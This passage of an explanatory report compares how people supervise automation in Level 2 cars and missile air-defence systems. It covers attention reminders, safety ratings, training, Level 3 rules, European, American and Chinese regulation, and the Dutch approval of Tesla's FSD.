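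When a distracted Level 2 driver does nothing, the car stays in control, whereas a distracted missile operator who does nothing may let the weapon shoot down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode, or let a real missile through in semi-automatic mode.

Doing nothing can also be the right choice. Kahn notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot watches while the computer flies the aircraft. Similarly, an operator facing a large missile attack might do better to let an automatic system work, provided no friendly aircraft were nearby.

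A driver who brakes gently for something harmless usually loses only a few seconds, although braking is not perfectly safe, as the deaths of drivers in stationary cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia show. For an air defence crew, holding fire can be deadly. In May 1987, two missiles from an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The crew had not fired a shot in defence. Sharp (1987) investigated the attack in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark*.

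How sure a crew should be before firing depends on what else the target might be. Suppose a real attack would kill 40 people on the ship, and a defensive missile always works. If the only alternative is a friendly fighter with two people aboard, firing saves lives on average once the chance of an attack exceeds 2 in 42, or about 5 per cent. If the alternative is an airliner carrying 290, the chance has to exceed 290 in 330, or about 88 per cent. Firing unless an aircraft is proven harmless might therefore make sense if the alternative is the fighter, but would be terrible if it is the airliner.

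A car can slow down and stop when its sensor data become unreliable, but a missile system has no comparably safe fallback. If it holds fire whenever the data are unclear, the ship may be lost, and if it fires, it may kill a planeload of passengers.

### Which findings from the road apply to weapons

Drivers and missile operators probably both tend to miss rare targets, since people have shown this tendency in tasks as different as judging road scenes and screening for breast cancer. A missile operator who has seen nothing dangerous for weeks is likely to need more evidence to recognise a real threat.

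During an attack, the same tendency could have the opposite effect, because people who expect many threats need less evidence to report one. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and the strike group had faced drones and missiles in the hour before the Gettysburg's crew fired. That experience may have made another missile seem likely when the jets appeared. Researchers would have to test this on trained crews.

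Victor found that people can look at a hazard and still trust the machine to handle it, and this probably applies to air defence operators too. The crew that shot down the Tornado and the Gettysburg's crew both saw the symbol on the screen, so an eye-tracking camera would have rated them as attentive, but they misjudged what the symbol represented.

Drivers' takeover times do not apply to missile operators, because an operator is already at the console and most of the delay comes from identifying the target and communicating with other people. We also cannot use Victor's 28 per cent as a miss rate for missile crews, because his drivers could see the obstacle directly.

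Relying on the machine's classification is a much greater problem with weapons than with cars, because drivers can check it by looking at the road. To doubt a missile symbol on the screen, an operator usually needs to know how the software assigns it, whether IFF is working and how many friendly aircraft are nearby. If the screen doesn't show this information, the operator can't get it by watching more closely.

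## Remedies that have been tried

Bainbridge argued that people are naturally unable to watch a reliable machine. If that is true, no remedy should help much. But if the failures on the road and in the Patriot batteries came mostly from poor design and training, people should miss fewer of the machine's errors once both improve. Carmakers, armies and airports have tried several remedies, but their tests usually measure whether people looked at the road or obeyed an alert, and seldom whether they caught more errors.

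### Attention reminders

The most common remedy in cars is the attention reminder. Sensors check the driver's hands or eyes, and if she seems to have stopped supervising, the car shows a message, then adds sounds or vibrations. If she still doesn't respond, the car slows down and may lock her out of the automated system for the rest of the trip.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how 14 people adapted to these reminders. None had used partial automation before, and each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked only for torque on the steering wheel. In about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and only 72 warnings escalated.

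Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders became 26 per cent more frequent per mile, while escalations became 64 per cent less frequent. The researchers found that in the seconds around each alert, drivers looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. They also let go of the wheel sooner once an alert had stopped. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before an alert escalated, so a company that counted only escalations would wrongly conclude that they had become much more attentive.

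The study was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the system locked a driver out. About half the warnings came when the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough, so more warnings don't always mean more inattention. IIHS acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to judge. Short lapses are less dangerous than long ones, but if they become frequent enough, the driver does little useful supervising between them.

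A driver-facing camera is a stricter check on attention than a steering-wheel torque sensor, but the Ford driver in San Antonio still repeatedly reset his car's timer with very brief glances at the road.

### What the safety ratings test

Safety ratings give carmakers a commercial reason to improve their safeguards. IIHS rated 14 systems in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Teammate, on the Lexus LS, was rated "acceptable", two others were "marginal" and 11 were "poor". IIHS does not appear to have published another full round since.

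To test the monitoring, engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. When testing hands-free systems, they also held a phone-sized foam block. No system passed every monitoring test. But in each rating category at least one system did well, and IIHS argued that carmakers could make some of the fixes with a software update. Both points support the view that much of the problem is poor design.

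Ford's systems met all the requirements for reminders and came very close to passing the monitoring tests, but BlueCruise didn't detect when the driver's hands were full. The Mustang Mach-E was rated poor overall. IIHS published these results nine days after the crash in Philadelphia, in which a BlueCruise driver was holding what looked like a phone, so the tests had found a closely related weakness. The tests were less suited to finding the fault in San Antonio, because the engineers looked away continuously when testing reminders instead of glancing back at the road every second or two.

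Euro NCAP, which publishes Europe's best-known crash-test ratings, has graded assisted driving separately since 2020. A car gets credit for steering and speed control only up to the score it earns for keeping the driver engaged. Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance in 2020 but 36 for engagement, and was graded "moderate". The method reflects the idea that a more capable car needs a stronger check on its driver. Euro NCAP's main star rating has given more weight to eye-tracking cameras since 2026.

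Both organisations rate the equipment, not the people using it. Neither appears to have shown that drivers of highly rated cars miss fewer errors.

### Giving the supervisor something to do

Another approach is to keep the person involved in the task. With cooperative steering, which Autopilot lacked, the driver can nudge the car sideways within its lane without switching the system off. Most of the systems IIHS tested in 2024 allowed this, but General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's two systems did not.

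The Volvo S90 was among the cars that allowed cooperative steering, in which the driver shares the steering with the system. If the older S90s in IIHS's month-long trial also allowed it, cooperative steering is clearly not enough on its own to keep drivers attentive, because one group of those drivers was doing something else about a third of the time. There seems to be no good public test of whether drivers who share the steering catch more silent failures.

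Laboratory evidence is better for a different form of involvement, in which the task is occasionally returned to the person. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with simulated flight tasks like those in the earlier complacency experiments. Participants supervised automated engine gauges for three half-hour sessions while doing two other tasks. One group had to monitor the gauges without automation for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been missing too many failures had to do so. The remaining participants kept the automation throughout.

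All participants detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did the task manually for ten minutes caught significantly more failures for the rest of the experiment. This is good evidence that a short change in the task can reduce complacency. But the experiment tested the benefit for only another 40 minutes, and failures were far more frequent than on a real road. Level 2 owners already drive by hand for part of most trips, yet many still become distracted when the system is on.

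Airports use a more deceptive method. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then gives the screener feedback on whether she was right to pass it. The added pictures also make targets less rare. If 1 bag in 100,000 holds a real threat and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her best threshold for suspicion under the earlier formula is 99,999. If the software adds a false threat to 1 bag in 50, the threshold falls to about 49.

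Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2007 with volunteers who searched images for targets. Several attempts to stop people from missing rare targets failed. But short bursts of searching with common targets and full feedback helped them keep a lower threshold for reporting a target afterwards, when targets were rare and they received no feedback. A lower threshold also brings more false alarms, and the volunteers were not professional screeners.

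Because the airport knows where the inserted targets are, it can also calculate how often each screener misses them. Neither carmakers nor armed forces can get a comparable figure from accident records.

The method would be risky on a live missile battery, because a fooled crew might launch a missile, whereas a fooled screener only delays a passenger. False tracks can also teach a crew to ignore real ones. In 2003, officers who had seen too many false tracks held their fire when fifteen missiles appeared on the screen. Exercises avoid the danger of a real launch, but crews usually know when they are in an exercise. In a car, the equivalent would be a deliberate error by the automation or an artificial hazard on the windscreen. The lane drift in Victor's second experiment showed that an error does not reliably put drivers on guard.

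### Training drivers and Patriot crews

Victor's experiments are also the best available test of driver training. The crash rate was 31 per cent among people who had read a short manual and 27 per cent among those with half an hour of training, so any benefit was too small for such an experiment to detect.

After the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley's team urged the US Army to rethink the role of Patriot operators and to train them to judge unclear situations instead of rehearsing fixed drills. The Army set up an advanced course, known as Patriot Top Gun, for experienced soldiers who could then teach their own units.

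Hawley doubted that changes of this kind were enough. Good judgement comes from long practice with difficult cases, and the Army tends to move soldiers to new jobs before they have had that practice. A course for selected soldiers also doesn't change the tasks that automation leaves to the operator. In *Patriot Wars*, published 14 years after the shootdowns, Hawley was still warning about badly trained crews.

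No public study compares how many false targets crews recognised before and after the changes. In the survey by Drzymala and colleagues, Patriot soldiers and trainers still ranked incomplete understanding of the system as a serious problem in 2019, which gives some support to Hawley's doubts. But the West Point cadets followed wrong advice from a machine about half as often as members of the public did. If training was the reason, it can help a great deal on some tasks.

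### Removing the supervisor

After a trial in which some drivers stopped watching the road, Google decided to work only on cars that would never need a driver to take over. In 2013 it had lent employees cars that drove themselves on motorways, for their commutes. The employees promised to watch the road and knew that cameras were filming them. In a 2015 report, Google described one who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone with. John Krafcik, then head of Google's successor company Waymo, said in 2017 that others had put on make-up or fallen asleep.

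Google never published how many employees misbehaved or for how long, so its trial cannot provide a miss rate. Removing the supervisor also suited Google because it wanted to run taxis. But Waymo's driverless cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so removing the supervisor can work if the machine is good enough. Waymo still faced the supervision problem during development, when its test cars carried safety operators, as Uber's did.

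Level 3 automation, in which the car is meant to warn the driver in time, is a less drastic solution. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations body that sets vehicle standards for Europe and many other countries, regulates systems that keep a car in its lane. While such a system is on, it must "manage all situations including failures" and avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

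When the car needs the driver back, it issues a takeover request and switches off any film or game on its own displays. If she doesn't respond, it performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which usually means slowing to a stop. It must give her at least ten seconds to respond before starting the manoeuvre, except in a severe failure. That is more than three times the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in Zhang's meta-analysis. The warning doesn't help with silent failures.

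Stopping is not always safe either. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025 with a driver assistance system on. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. These were not Level 3 cars, and the public doesn't know why they stopped, because Tesla had the explanation blacked out in its reports to the regulator.

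Regulation 157 originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h in a single lane. RDW's *ALKS* explains that the amended version allows 130 km/h and lane changes. Few carmakers have used that freedom:

- Honda leased about 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021 and stopped making the model the following year.
- Mercedes sold Drive Pilot in Germany from 2022, at first for traffic up to 60 km/h and later 95 km/h, and also offered it in California and Nevada. In January 2026 it left the system out of its revised S-Class, reportedly because of weak demand and high costs.
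- BMW introduced a 60 km/h system on its 7 Series in Germany in 2024.
- China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for limited use on certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

With so few cars on the road, nobody has enough data to say how safe Level 3 is in everyday use.

### European rules on driver monitoring

Most cars with partial automation remain at Level 2. In Europe, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires these cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The table compares the regulation's deadlines for a driver who keeps looking away with those in IIHS's voluntary ratings. The distances assume a speed of 70 mph.

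| What the car must do | UN Regulation 171 | Distance covered by then | IIHS ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the driver to look up | 5 s | 156 m | 10 s |
| Make the warning stronger | 8 s | 250 m | 20 s |
| Tell her to take control | 13 s | 407 m | No separate deadline |
| Begin an emergency slowdown or stop | 18 s | 563 m | 35 s |

The UN deadlines are much tighter, but a car can still cover over 150 metres before the first warning. UNECE's 2024 text also lets a car count the driver as attentive again after a look at the road lasting only 200 milliseconds, if that is long enough in the situation. A glance of the same length usually reset Ford's timer. The regulation does require manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away from the road, but largely lets them decide how. It allows but does not require cooperative steering.

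More recent rules give the driver less to do. In January 2026, UN delegates endorsed amendments that let a car overtake without asking the driver to confirm, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Its publisher, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), is a Brussels road safety group that opposes the change. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere. IIHS, by contrast, marks a system down if it changes lanes without the driver's approval.

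The governments concerned adopted the amendments in June, along with a separate regulation for self-driving cars (UNECE, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*). The amendments also call for better monitoring of disengaged drivers. Countries have six months after being notified to object to new UN vehicle rules, and enough objections block them (European Commission, 2025), so those adopted in June were probably not yet in force in early December.

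### The European decision on Tesla

Tesla's FSD goes further than those amendments, because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in cities and on rural roads. The Dutch authority RDW approved it on 10 April 2026 under Article 39, an exemption for technology that doesn't fit the normal EU rules. Under RDW's terms, the driver must keep her hands free to take the wheel at once, and the car tracks her eyes. If she keeps failing to pay attention, the car eventually locks her out of FSD for a time.

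RDW tested the system for more than a year and a half and argues that continuous, strict monitoring makes it safer than other driver assistance systems. Popa reports that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in detail.

RDW also says that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. If so, Europeans can learn less about their own version from the American investigations into FSD, and also from the North American crash figures that Tesla included in its evidence for European approval.

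In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC asked the European Commission to delay a decision until there had been a public debate. It pointed out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate crashes involving assisted-driving systems. Britain and Japan had already asked the UN to pause its work on new rules for assisted driving while countries gained experience with the existing ones.

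Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch approval, and Italy is the largest to begin a rollout, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. The committee that decides had not voted by 5 December and was due to meet next on 15 December.

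Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). It has also cut the margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit in Europe from 50 to 10 per cent, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission wants further safety changes before any EU-wide approval.

### American and Chinese rules, and the Pentagon's directive

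American carmakers certify their own cars, and regulators step in afterwards if they find a defect. No federal rule requires a Level 2 car to monitor its driver. In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to introduce one, requiring the same improvements in monitoring that it had asked Ford to make. NHTSA does not appear to have proposed such a rule by December.

The NTSB also recorded that NHTSA had not acted acceptably on an older request to make manufacturers report how many miles people drive with these systems on. The federal crash database lacks this figure.

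In April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as autonomous driving. That September it published a draft compulsory standard that would require Level 2 systems to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The standard is planned to take effect in 2027.

Directive 3000.09, which covers American weapons, concentrates on training and displays. Operators and commanders must learn what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions, and the armed forces must review that training periodically. The controls must make sense to a trained operator, show the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display that prominently showed a fault in the IFF might have helped the Gettysburg's new shift. The directive's 2023 text, which the Pentagon may since have replaced, sets no minimum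 share of wrong engagements that an operator must be able to stop.

### How much strict monitoring can achieve

Monitoring reduces the most obvious kind of inattention. In Victor's experiments, reminders greatly reduced long glances away from the road. In many of the Autopilot crashes NHTSA examined, the driver had at least five seconds to respond to a visible hazard, so a system that made drivers look up sooner could well have saved some lives.

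The opposing argument is that a camera can get a driver to look back at the road but can't make her understand the traffic she has missed or realise that the car won't brake. UNECE accepts part of this in Regulation 171, warning that drivers tend to supervise less as a system improves and acknowledging that monitoring cannot directly detect whether a driver is mentally engaged. Yet it also says that where a car may not fully comply with traffic rules, the driver's involvement is "deemed to compensate for this".

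The value of monitoring depends on how well people supervise when they are looking at the road. In the earlier invented example, cars made 1,000 silent errors, 50 of them while the driver was distracted. Drivers who were watching the road missed 2 per cent of the errors and distracted drivers missed 80 per cent, which led to 59 crashes. If monitoring halved the number of errors that occurred while the driver was distracted, there would be about 40 crashes, a third fewer. But if drivers who were watching the road missed 25 per cent, close to the rate on Victor's test track, there would be about 278 crashes without monitoring, and a monitor that ended all distraction would reduce that only to 250.

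Strict monitoring should therefore help most with hazards that stay in view for a long time, such as a lorry stopped on a straight road, and least with those that appear suddenly and leave the driver a second or two to decide whether the car has detected them. A regulator could measure the difference by staging failures without warning for ordinary owners on a test track and counting how many they missed, much as airports test screeners with fake bombs. No current rule appears to set a maximum miss rate.
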